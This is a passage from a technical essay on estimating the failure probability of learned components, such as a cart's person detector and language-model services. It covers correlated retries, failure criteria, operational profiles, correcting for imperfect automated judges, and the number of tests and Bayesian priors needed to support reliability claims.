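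### Why a retry is not a fresh trial

The same error threatens any component that gives the same answer to the same input. In the notation of the pfd formula, the probability that $k$ attempts on one input all fail is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)^k$$

For a deterministic program, $F(x)$ is 0 or 1, so $F(x)^k = F(x)$ and the sum equals the pfd for every $k$. Raising the pfd to the power $k$ is correct only if each attempt uses a new, independently drawn input.

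A trained detector with fixed parameters normally behaves this way too. The illustrative cart's detector misses a person in a picture with probability 0.001, and only after dark in heavy rain. When the camera takes another picture a tenth of a second after a miss, it is still dark and raining, so the probability of missing the person in both pictures is 0.001, not the one in a million obtained by squaring 0.001. Real pictures change a little from one to the next, and a small change can sometimes turn a miss into a detection, so the true figure usually lies somewhere between these two values and has to be measured.

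Research on vehicle perception has dealt with this problem for some time. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that misses correlate over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a distant car's black surface that absorbs the laser scanner's light. In a safety case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10% of pictures and the misses were independent, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if the detector always misses one stopped car in a thousand, the probability is at least 10⁻³.

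When a language model samples its output at random, a second attempt can succeed where the first failed, and how often it does depends on the task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore gives each task its own success probability and computes the benefit of retries from that. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on language models that used software tools to attempt 507 business tasks twenty times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of single attempts. If every attempt were independent and had that chance of success, the model would succeed twenty times in a row about 0.002% of the time, but the task-by-task results give an estimate of 46.89%. The model does some tasks reliably and seldom or never manages others, and a retry helps only with the tasks in between.

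Some wrong answers are nearly as fixed as Michael's. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one in which the model's most probable answer is wrong and fifteen further random samples all mean the same thing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering makes a model's errors more consistent under repeated sampling. Asking the model again or taking a vote among its answers does not protect against these errors.

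Repeated attempts also don't add to the number of demands tested. Running the cart's detector a thousand times on one picture counts as one test. The 507 business tasks with twenty attempts each amount to 507 sampled demands, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* correctly computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks with their twenty outcomes kept together. For a retry branch, an event tree needs the probability that the next attempt fails given that the last one did. At the gate, this probability is 1 for an authorised user who types the right PIN both times.

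## Defining failure and conditions of use for a learned component

Before running any sessions at the gate, Zhu had a specification of what the program should do with each card and PIN, and knew how likely users were to present each one. Testers of a learned component have to construct the specification and the probabilities themselves.

Zhao lists ten questions that an assessor must settle before modelling reliability, and answers them for a coin toss, safety software, an image classifier, an autonomous vehicle and a language-model service. Four are about statistics: what random process produces the failures, whether observations depend on one another, how to estimate the failure probability and its uncertainty, and which changes make the estimate obsolete. The other six are about failure and use, and the table summarizes Zhao's answers to them for four of the cases.

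| | Coin toss | Safety software | Image classifier | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | chance of heads | pfd of the safety function | chance of misclassifying an input | chance of failure, or expected severity, per task |
| One observation | a toss | a demand | a prediction | a bounded task, perhaps of several turns |
| Failure | tails | function not performed as specified | wrong class, perhaps weighted by class | false or unsafe answer, privacy loss, unresolved task, in degrees |
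| Oracle | a look at the coin | specification and logs | reference labels, some of them wrong | rules, people or another model, with possible bias |
| Operational profile | the toss itself | demands the plant produces | inputs met in deployment | shifting mix of users, intents, languages and histories |
| Variation within a demand | none | tolerances in the requirements | small changes that keep the label | wording, format, order of the context |

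The second row matters for the illustrative cart, whose camera takes ten pictures a second. A person who steps into the cart's path counts as one demand, however many pictures show them.

### From the hazard to the failure criterion

Overall accuracy is a poor failure criterion. If one yard picture in a thousand shows a person in the cart's path, a program that never reports a person classifies 99.9% of the pictures correctly but fails on every demand.

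Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start from the hazard instead. Their example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They first carry out a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to a system's data flows and asks what each deviation would cause. A wrong value passed from object detection to obstacle avoidance may come from a misclassification and may bring the robot too close to a pipeline. The team links cause and consequence by a chain of intermediate events, which becomes a path in a fault tree with the misclassification as a basic event.

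Engineers can also work backward through the tree from a tolerable probability for the hazard to a target for the classifier. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable probability on the records of human divers and remote operators, but concede that such records are scarce.

The tree also separates errors that affect safety from those that don't, whereas an accuracy score weights them equally. In the traffic-light example, labelling a red light green is critical to safety, while labelling a green light red only affects performance.

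The failure criterion for the illustrative cart follows from its speed and brakes. Suppose the cart drives at 2 metres a second and needs 1 metre to stop. If a person steps out 4 metres ahead, the brakes must come on within 1.5 seconds, and the detector fails if it has not reported an obstacle in the path by then. If the person steps out 2.5 metres ahead, the limit is 0.75 seconds. A report that takes one second is in time at 4 metres but counts as a failure at 2.5 metres.

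By this criterion, some errors that lower the detector's accuracy are not failures. For example, the detector may miss the person in the first five pictures but find them in the sixth, or it may label them a pallet, for which the cart also brakes. Correct detections after the deadline would raise the accuracy but would not protect the person. Dong and colleagues developed their argument only for classification and left location, timing and tracking for later work, so their method would need to be extended to cover the cart.

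On some demands, the cart can't stop in time even if the detector reports the person instantly, for example when somebody steps out half a metre ahead. The analyst should put these demands on a separate branch. Otherwise they inflate the detector's pfd by an amount that retraining can't reduce.

### Grading severity

A late report may still slow the cart before it hits someone, so late reports and misses should lead to different end states in the output tree.

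A claim about a language model can work in the same way. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support model that answers billing questions. The claim counts only failures of severity grade 3 or higher, which include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data and a false report that the problem has been solved. An awkward phrase doesn't count. The buyer accepts the model only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of grade 3 or higher, per conversation, is below 2.5%. In Zhao's invented result, the estimate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance.

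*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) combines failure probability and severity into one number for automated vehicles. For each critical scenario, such as a burst tyre, it multiplies the scenario's likelihood by the pfd in that scenario and by a value for the harm, then adds up the results. This number is convenient for deciding where to test more, but it gives a failure of severity 1,000 that occurs once in 10,000 demands the same weight as one of severity 1 that occurs once in 10 demands. A risk assessment usually has to report the two separately, which an event tree does by keeping its end states distinct.

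An output may also be neither right nor wrong. In a study that Zhao cites, Zhou and colleagues classified answers from several families of language models as correct, avoidant or incorrect. Models tuned to follow instructions were more often correct, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether an avoidant answer is a failure depends on the scenario. If the illustrative detector answers "uncertain" and the cart stops, the person is safe, and the stop counts towards the rate of unnecessary braking.

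### Who decides that an output was a failure

Sometimes an outside record defines failure. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested language models that read a chemical's web page and return its official hazard codes. They counted an answer as correct only if its codes matched the European Chemicals Agency's record exactly, and they gave no credit for agreement between models. Three of the nine substances have no harmonised classification, so for those they used the industry classification that the agency displays.

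For pictures, Dong and colleagues extend known labels to neighbouring inputs. They observe that in real image collections, pictures with different true labels lie at least a certain distance apart when compared pixel by pixel, so a picture very close to a labelled one can take its label. Where there is no labelled picture nearby, the method treats the classifier's own majority vote as the truth, so a region where the network is consistently wrong counts as free of failures. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label the doubtful regions.

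In most other cases the oracle is a person or another model, and either can be wrong. Suppose the illustrative detector has a true pfd of 0.0001 and the oracle wrongly flags 1 good output in 1,000. In 100,000 tests there will be about 10 real failures and about 100 false flags. A perfect detector would also get about 100 flags. The flagged share stays near 0.001 however good the detector is, so a tester who treats that share as the pfd can't support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

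False flags make a good component look bad, but missed failures are more dangerous because they can put a bad one into service. A judge that overlooks half of all failures halves the apparent pfd, and the error is not visible in the results.

### Correcting for a judge with known error rates

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Let $f$ be the share of outputs that the judge flags, $a$ the probability that it flags a good output, and $s$ the probability that it flags a real failure. Flags come from both groups:

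$$f = \text{pfd}\cdot s + (1-\text{pfd})\cdot a$$

Solving for the pfd gives

$$\text{pfd} = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

which is valid as long as the judge flags real failures more often than good outputs. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. They state it for accuracy, which is 1 minus the failure probability.

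If the judge in the example above catches 90% of real failures, the 100,000 tests produce about 109 flags, 9 of them real. The formula then gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is the correct pfd. Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected share of flagged tests can be too high or too low. With these error rates, it overstates any pfd below about 0.01 and understates any pfd above that.

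However, 109 is only the average number of flags. The count varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of about 10, which is more than the 9 flags that come from real failures, so the standard error of the corrected estimate is larger than the pfd. Slightly fewer than one campaign in five would produce under 100 flags and therefore a negative estimate.

More tests reduce this error but not the uncertainty in $a$, which also has to be measured. If $a$ is really 0.0011 and the tester assumes 0.001, the estimated pfd doubles. To know $a$ with a standard error of 0.00002, a fifth of the pfd, the tester needs trustworthy verdicts on about 2.5 million good outputs, and a tester who can get those doesn't need the judge. The other rate, $s$, is much easier to measure. A hundred known failures give it a standard error of 0.03, which shifts the estimated pfd by only about 3%.

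The correction works much better for coarse claims. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and about 200 cases with human labels are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. Even for coarse claims, though, the intervals can still be wide. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several estimators on real judges. The 90% confidence intervals from the Rogan–Gladen formula were between 0.76 and 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from the best alternatives were about a third as wide and still reliable.

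Lee and colleagues defend the older formula by arguing that rival methods can become biased when the human-labelled cases have a different mix from the tests. The formula still works when the mix of good and bad outputs differs, but it assumes that $a$ and $s$ are the same in both sets. That is doubtful if one set has more fog, because a reviewer will probably make more mistakes spotting a grey coat in fog than in sunshine. It is safer to measure the error rates separately for each condition.

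The human labels also have errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a tester treats them as the truth, the measured error rates describe the judge's agreement with the annotator. If the annotator's own error rates are known, the tester can also correct for those, provided that the judge and the annotator err independently on outputs of the same true quality. I expect this condition to fail often, because what is hard for a person to see is frequently hard for a model too. Comparing their judgments can't reveal mistakes that they share.

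A tester can avoid much of this problem by using the judge only to select outputs for human review. A careful reviewer can go through the 109 flagged recordings, discard the false flags and keep the real failures. This review doesn't catch the failures that the judge missed, and a random check of the unflagged outputs will hardly ever find one, because there is only about one among 99,891. To measure how many failures the judge misses, testers have to give it known failures that resemble the ones the component produces.

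A simpler solution for the illustrative cart is to have testers push a dummy into its path. The oracle is then very accurate, because the testers know the dummy is there and a clock shows when the report came. However, the testers choose the light, weather and distance, so the tests don't show how often each condition occurs in the yard.

### Building a profile from logs, simulation or a declared scope

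Usage logs are the most direct source for an operational profile. Haensel and colleagues collect driving data from a fleet, sort the inputs (planned path, position, speed and orientation) into bins, and divide the count in each bin by the total. A fleet fills the bins faster than a single vehicle would, and the manufacturer can update the profile when the cars move to a new city.

Raw counts assign zero probability to a bin that no vehicle has visited. Tunctürk and colleagues propose an interval instead. If $m$ of the $M$ demands in a log belong to a class, its share lies between

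$$\frac{m}{M+w}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m+w}{M+w}$$

where $w$ is a small number, chosen in advance, that stands for the weight of prior belief. Suppose the log of the illustrative cart has 20 people stepping out, one of them in fog. With $w = 2$, the share of fog is between 0.045 and 0.136. With ten in fog out of 200, it is between 0.050 and 0.059. A class that never occurred in those 200 demands could still have a share of up to 0.01.

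A log can also omit the demands that matter most. If the cart records a demand only when its detector reports a person, the log omits everyone the detector missed. This barely distorts the shares if misses are rare, but the yard cannot count failures from such a log and would need an independent record, for instance from a fixed camera. Zhao mentions similar gaps for language models, where important groups of tasks may be sparse, privacy rules limit what the operator may keep, and users report only some of their bad experiences.

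Before a system is in use there are no logs, so the maker may have to declare the conditions of use. For automated vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain. Zhao stresses that a list of permitted conditions becomes a profile only when each has a probability. A declared limit also has to be enforced. If carts must stop when visibility drops below 30 metres, failure of the visibility sensor belongs in the fault tree.

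Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a profile rather than estimating one, with 20% of demands concerning substances with a single hazard statement and 80% concerning substances with several. When they varied the single-statement share from 5% to 35%, the range of failure probabilities for their system of three voting models widened from 0.026 to 0.038. Trying other profiles in this way takes little effort and shows whether better usage data would be worth paying for.

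Simulation can supply conditions that are rare or dangerous in reality. Dong and colleagues ran their underwater robot through repeated missions in a simulated tank with random disturbances. If the simulated pictures are realistic enough, simulation can help to estimate the failure probability within a condition such as fog. But the programmer chooses how often fog occurs in the simulator, so the share of use that takes place in fog has to come from another source.

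Language-model studies often use benchmarks in place of real conditions of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, weight four test sets by size and warn that this weighting isn't suitable for real deployments. Their results show how much the failure rate depends on the weights. The older model GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% in another. If a user asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, the model would fail 12.7% of the time, or 41.2% with the proportions reversed.

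### Why pictures and text have no natural list of inputs

Zhu could assign a probability to each of ten cards, but nobody can do this for pictures, since almost every combination of pixel values is noise that no camera would record. Text has a similar problem, because people can word the same request in countless ways.

Dong and colleagues begin with a toy problem in which each input is two numbers between 0 and 1. They divide the square of possible inputs into 250 × 250 cells and estimate from data how often inputs fall into each cell (the profile). They then estimate the classifier's failure probability in each cell, multiply it by the cell's frequency, and add up the results. The failure probability is 0.0049 when weighted by the profile, compared with 0.0030 for a plain average over the cells, because the inputs cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier makes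 most of its mistakes.

A third number would raise the count from 62,500 cells to about 15.6 million, so the grid is impractical for pictures. Dong and colleagues instead train a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers (eight for the underwater robot) and rebuild the picture from them. They estimate the profile in this smaller space and test a sample of regions from it. This assumes that the collected pictures represent actual use, which they admit is often false because developers tend to collect training data in balanced amounts. Compression adds another risk, because the rebuilt pictures keep the essential features of the objects but blur the background, where fog may appear in a yard detector's pictures.

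Zhao suggests describing use in two layers. The operational profile gives the frequency of each demand at a coarse level, such as "customer disputes a late fee". A second distribution gives the frequency of each concrete form of that demand, such as its wording or layout. In a study by Sclar and colleagues that Zhao cites, changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. This figure does not measure how often users meet the bad formats. If testers sample complete requests from real use, the sample already includes this variation, and they must not count it a second time.

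### Classes of similar difficulty

A workable compromise is to divide the demands into a few classes and estimate each class's share of demands and its pfd. Tunctürk and colleagues require that demands within a class be exchangeable with respect to difficulty, meaning that before a test there is no reason to expect the component to do worse on one than on another. They suggest forming the classes from features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task or the evidence available. The shares and pfds then combine as they do for the branches of an input tree.

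The classes must also be recognisable from the input. In their experiment the classes are not, because the number of hazard statements is part of the answer the model has to find. They note that sorting a usage log into these classes would need a substitute visible beforehand, such as the size of the molecule. Likewise, "visibility under 50 metres" works as a class for the cart because an instrument can measure it, while "pictures the detector finds hard" does not.

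Now suppose the illustrative cart moves to a yard on a foggy coast, with a detector that sometimes fails in every condition.

| Condition | Share of demands | pfd in this condition | Contribution to the overall pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| Fog | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00050 |
| **All demands** | **1.00** | | **0.00082** |

Fog accounts for one demand in twenty and about 61% of the failures. The overall pfd of 0.00082 is right for a scenario that can begin at any time. But suppose that when fog closes the nearby harbour, waiting lorry drivers leave their cabs and walk across the cart's route. Like the night shift, this scenario changes the mix of conditions. It occurs only in fog, so its pfd is 0.01, about twelve times the overall figure.

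The analyst can't see this from the figure 0.00082 alone. The input tree reveals it because it requires the probability of each condition given the scenario, and here the probability of fog is 1. A formula that treats the conditions and the scenario separately can give the wrong result. Haensel and colleagues, for example, assume that the shares of the driving classes are independent of how likely the critical scenario is. That may be reasonable for a burst tyre, but for the lorry drivers it would give fog a share of 0.05 and produce 0.00082 again.

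The same question arises within the fog class. Suppose four fifths of the foggy demands occur in light haze, where the detector's pfd is 0.0025, and one fifth in dense fog, where it is 0.04. The average is still 0.01. If the harbour closes only in dense fog, the right figure for the lorry drivers is 0.04, and the fog class is too broad.

Ten thousand demands drawn from this yard's profile would include about 500 in fog, with about five failures, four of them in dense fog. If the testers recorded only "fog", they couldn't tell afterwards that most of the failures occurred in dense fog. Recording the measured visibility for every test takes little effort and lets an analyst split the class later, when a scenario arises that nobody considered during testing.

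## How many tests a claim requires

Once testers can draw demands from a profile and judge each answer, the number of demands they need to run depends on the failure probability they want to claim and how sure they want to be. It doesn't depend on the size of the software, so the calculation is the same for the gate's 553 lines as for a trained network with millions of parameters.

### The bound when no test fails

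If a component fails on a randomly drawn demand with probability $p$, it gets through one demand with probability $1-p$. It gets through $n$ independent demands with probability $(1-p)^n$. Suppose the illustrative detector has a pfd of 0.001. It would then pass 2,995 demands in a row only 5% of the time, and a worse detector would do so less often still. Testers who accept a component after 2,995 straight successes will therefore accept one with a pfd of 0.001 or more at most 5% of the time. In general, $n$ failure-free tests support the claim "pfd below $p$" at 95% confidence when

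$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{that is,}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$ this is close to $3/p$. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the multiple of $1/p$ as 3 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

| Claim | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
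| pfd below 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| pfd below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing that a pfd is ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests, but raising confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% takes only a third more. For a pfd of 0.001, *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a report for the Finnish nuclear regulator, gives 6,904 tests at 99.9% confidence and 9,205 at 99.99%. The Finnish rules it cites required reactor shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence", which at 95% confidence means about 300,000 tests.

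The software's target failure probability is often the system's target minus the hardware's contribution. *A quantitative software testing method for hardware and software integrated systems* (Tang and Lu, 2014) gives the example of an emergency shutdown system for a chemical plant that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The hardware, which engineers check once a year, accounts for an average of 0.0007, which leaves at most 0.0003 for the software. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes roughly 15,300 failure-free tests.

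### When some tests fail, and use by the hour

A failure doesn't have to end the campaign. If $k$ of $n$ tests fail, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

For large $n$, the solutions are close to $3.0/n$ after no failures, $4.7/n$ after one, $6.3/n$ after two and $7.8/n$ after three. Three failures in 10,000 tests give an estimate of 0.0003 and an upper bound of 0.00078.

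Continuous use has a matching formula. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, independently of one another, their number in $T$ hours follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^k}{k!}$$

The probability of no failures is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 0.05 when $\lambda T$ is about 3, so the same multiples apply with hours in place of tests. If the illustrative cart makes three unnecessary stops in 500 hours, the upper bound on the rate of such stops is 7.8/500, or about 0.016 an hour.

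### What the rule costs the developer

The zero-failure test protects the buyer but rejects many good components. A detector with a pfd of exactly 0.001 passes all 2,995 tests 5% of the time, as intended. A detector with half that pfd passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of that pfd passes 74% of the time. The developer can improve these odds by agreeing to run more tests, with a few failures allowed.

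| Failures allowed | Tests needed to claim 0.001 | Passes if pfd is 0.001 | Passes if pfd is 0.0005 | Passes if pfd is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 5% | 46% | 99% |

Even a coarse claim can require thousands of tests if an acceptable model is to have a good chance of passing. In Zhao's example, testers had to show that a customer-support model's failure probability was below 2.5% per conversation, which takes 119 failure-free conversations. A model with a true failure probability of 1.8% meets the requirement but would pass this test only about 12% of the time. To give it an 80% chance, the testers would need roughly 2,800 conversations and would have to allow up to about 55 failures.

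The buyer and the developer have to agree on the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests, and each time the detector has too many failures to pass, they extend the campaign to the next row of the table. A detector exactly at the target then has four chances to pass, and the probability that it passes on one of them is about 11%. Retraining raises a similar problem, because a developer can easily produce new versions of a network. If a developer submits twenty versions that all have a pfd of 0.001, each for a fresh round of 2,995 tests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

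Software engineers have disagreed about how many tests a program needs after it fails and is repaired, and Korhonen and colleagues compare two rules. Parnas and colleagues discard all earlier results and run the original number of tests again, since a repair can make a program worse. Littlewood and Wright keep the earlier results, including failures, and raise the total number of tests. For a pfd of 0.001 at 99% confidence, they require 4,602 tests in total if none fail, 6,635 if one fails and 8,402 if two fail, regardless of when the failures happen.

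Neither rule is always stricter. If the program fails on test 100, Littlewood and Wright require 6,535 more successes, and Parnas and colleagues require 4,602. If it fails on test 4,000, Littlewood and Wright require only 2,635 more, while Parnas and colleagues still require 4,602. Korhonen and colleagues also find it odd that each further failure adds fewer tests than the one before (2,033, then 1,767, then 1,639), since an engineer would trust the program less after each one. The formula only counts failures, so it leaves out the suspicion that a team that has made three mistakes has made others. For a learned component, the rule of Parnas and colleagues seems safer. Retraining can change its answers on demands it used to handle correctly, so the old successes are weak evidence about the new version.

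### What the formula takes for granted

The binomial calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, the demands come from the right profile, the oracle is correct and the component stays the same throughout.

Independence can fail even when every recording shows a different person. Suppose the illustrative detector misses everyone in snow, and it snows on one working day in fifty, so its pfd is 0.02. Among 2,995 demands drawn independently from the whole year, about 60 would fall in snow, and the test would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if the testers make all the recordings on thirty days, about a hundred a day, the chance that it snows on none of those days is 0.98³⁰, or 55%, so a detector with twenty times the target pfd would pass more than half the time.

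The calculation also assumes that each demand starts from the same state. Ladkin points out that many protection systems satisfy this because they reset after every demand. He is more doubtful about an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours, which would be more than enough to support a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour if each hour counted as an independent trial. Since the system's state carries over from one hour to the next, he suggests counting each run from start-up to shutdown as one trial. If runs last 1,000 hours, the record contains only 100,000 trials. For a chat assistant that remembers earlier messages, the whole conversation should likewise count as one trial.

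A sample supports a claim about a population if both come from the same distribution, so such a record can be useful even if its input sequences never recur. Ladkin argues that it is almost useless because no sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown ever occurs twice, and the future would have to repeat exactly those in the record. This requirement is too strict. Opinion polls do not require the people polled to vote twice, and requiring exact repetition would also make it impossible to test a camera system, because no picture ever recurs.

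His examples of a wrong profile are more convincing. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that stops the normal function and is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's operating records don't contain that combination, so a customer whose equipment occasionally sends it will see failures that don't appear in the records. In another case, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

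When nobody knows the operational profile, Tang and Lu suggest drawing inputs uniformly from everything the program could receive. This may be a tolerable stopgap for a shutdown system with a few sensors, but for a camera it would produce only images of coloured noise.

If the oracle notices only a share $s$ of real failures, $n$ tests with no recorded failures support a pfd bound of about $3/(ns)$. If it misses half of the failures, 2,995 tests with no recorded failures support a bound of 0.002. Ladkin adds that one failure can hide another, and that the hidden failures also count.

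If the developer updates the detector after 1,500 tests, only the remaining 1,495 count toward the version that goes into service, and they support a claim of only 0.002. For a language model, Zhao's definition of the version includes, besides the network, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the method of sampling words, the documents the model can retrieve and the filters around it. A provider may alter any of these during a test campaign.

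### Adding prior belief

A confidence of 95% describes the test result, as Korhonen and colleagues stress. A component that did not meet the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of producing that result. The figure is easy to misread as a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which is how Ladkin explains it. The difference matters when good components are rare. Suppose nine out of ten detectors on the market have a pfd of 0.001, just too high to meet the target, and one in ten has a pfd of 0.0001. If 1,000 detectors each take the 2,995 tests, about 45 bad ones and 74 good ones will pass. So 38% of the accepted detectors will be bad, even if the testers make no mistake.

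To get the probability that a particular detector meets the target, the assessor needs a prior. With a beta prior, Beta($a$, $b$), the average of the updated distribution after $f$ failures in $n$ tests is

$$\frac{a+f}{a+b+n}$$

In *Estimating the Probability of Failure When Testing Reveals No Failures* (1992), Miller, Morell and colleagues proposed this kind of estimate for software that has passed every test. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely and gives the estimate $1/(n+2)$. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives $0.5/(n+1)$, which Zhu used for the gate. After 2,995 successes the two averages are 0.00033 and 0.00017. Both are far below the 0.001 bound because the bound is an upper limit on the pfd, not an average.

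Upper limits also depend on the prior. The uniform prior saves one test compared with the classical formula. The Jeffreys prior cuts the number of tests by about a third, although Korhonen and colleagues describe its limit as close to the uniform one, and it would look close on their logarithmic charts. Assessors with evidence that the pfd is low can build it into the prior. Beta(1, 1000), for example, has the same effect on the limit as 1,000 successful tests. An assessor who adopts it is 63% sure, before testing begins, that the pfd is below 0.001.

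Few people hold a belief as detailed as a beta distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, introduced by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), asks the assessor for only a part of the prior and then assumes the least favourable distribution that agrees with it. Say the assessor states a probability $\theta$ that the pfd is at most some small value $\varepsilon$, and wants to know how probable it is, after $n$ successes, that the pfd is at most a larger value $p$. The least favourable prior makes the good detectors as bad as the statement allows, with a pfd of exactly $\varepsilon$. It puts all the others just above $p$, where they miss the target but still pass the tests as often as possible. The resulting confidence is

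$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The table gives the number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.0001 for the conservative method.

| Starting point | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| Classical bound, no prior | 2,995 |
| Uniform prior | 2,994 |
| Beta(1, 1000) prior | 1,995 |
| Jeffreys prior | about 1,920 |
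| Conservative, 10% sure that pfd ≤ 0.0001 | 5,710 |
| Conservative, 50% sure | 3,270 |
| Conservative, 90% sure | 830 |

The least trusting of the three conservative assessors needs seven times as many tests as the most trusting. The most trusting needs 2,165 fewer tests than the classical bound requires, but has to justify a 90% prior probability that the detector is good. The 10% row matches the market described above, where only one detector in ten is good. An assessor who knew those proportions would need 5,710 tests to be 95% sure that a detector that passed was good.

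Although more successes can always make up for a failure with a beta prior, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that under some partial priors in the conservative method, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure. The three conservative assessors in the table would be in this position. Being 90% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0001 is compatible with being 90% sure that it is zero, and one failure would rule out zero. All the remaining probability would then lie on detectors that miss the target. To avoid this, assessors have to state more of their beliefs at the outset, for example how much of the 90% is belief in a perfect program.

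An assessor can include doubt about independence in the prior in the same way. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) again takes the worst case, in which the tests may be linked so that a clean run is unlikely if the component meets the target and likely if it doesn't, as with the thirty snowless days. A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes beliefs under which an endless run of successes eventually lowers a conservative assessor's confidence, because it starts to look like linked results from a system that isn't quite good enough. This is a reason to state something definite about dependence, for example by recording on how many separate days the demands arose.

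### One failure in a billion hours

The rules for airliner flight controls are usually read as allowing 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a rate far outside the range of these tables. Demonstrating it at 95% confidence takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It calculated the average wait for a single failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

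They also checked whether a tester could reach the target failure rate by finding and fixing faults and extrapolating the trend. They fitted a trend line to the debugging records of six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that the trend would hold down to the target. Even then, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

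Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit in the same year by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior belief, a program that has run for $t$ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failure. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free running. A strong prior could make up for missing test hours, but nearly all the confidence would then come from the prior. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more must essentially believe the program is that reliable before testing it.

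They looked for evidence that could justify such a prior and found little. One candidate is the development method's record. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable program ten times out of ten, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that it will succeed again is 11/12. The remaining one-in-twelve chance that the next program falls short is too high to support a claim of one in a billion.

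British nuclear guidelines of the period avoided the problem by never crediting safety-critical software with a pfd better than 10⁻⁴, so designers had to add other protection. Demands on software have since grown. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to reach a pfd of 10⁻⁷, while the one proposed for the UK's EPR reactors had to reach 10⁻⁹. They also reject the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that some readers attribute to them, and argue that the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect and the money available for tests.

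### What cheap computing changes

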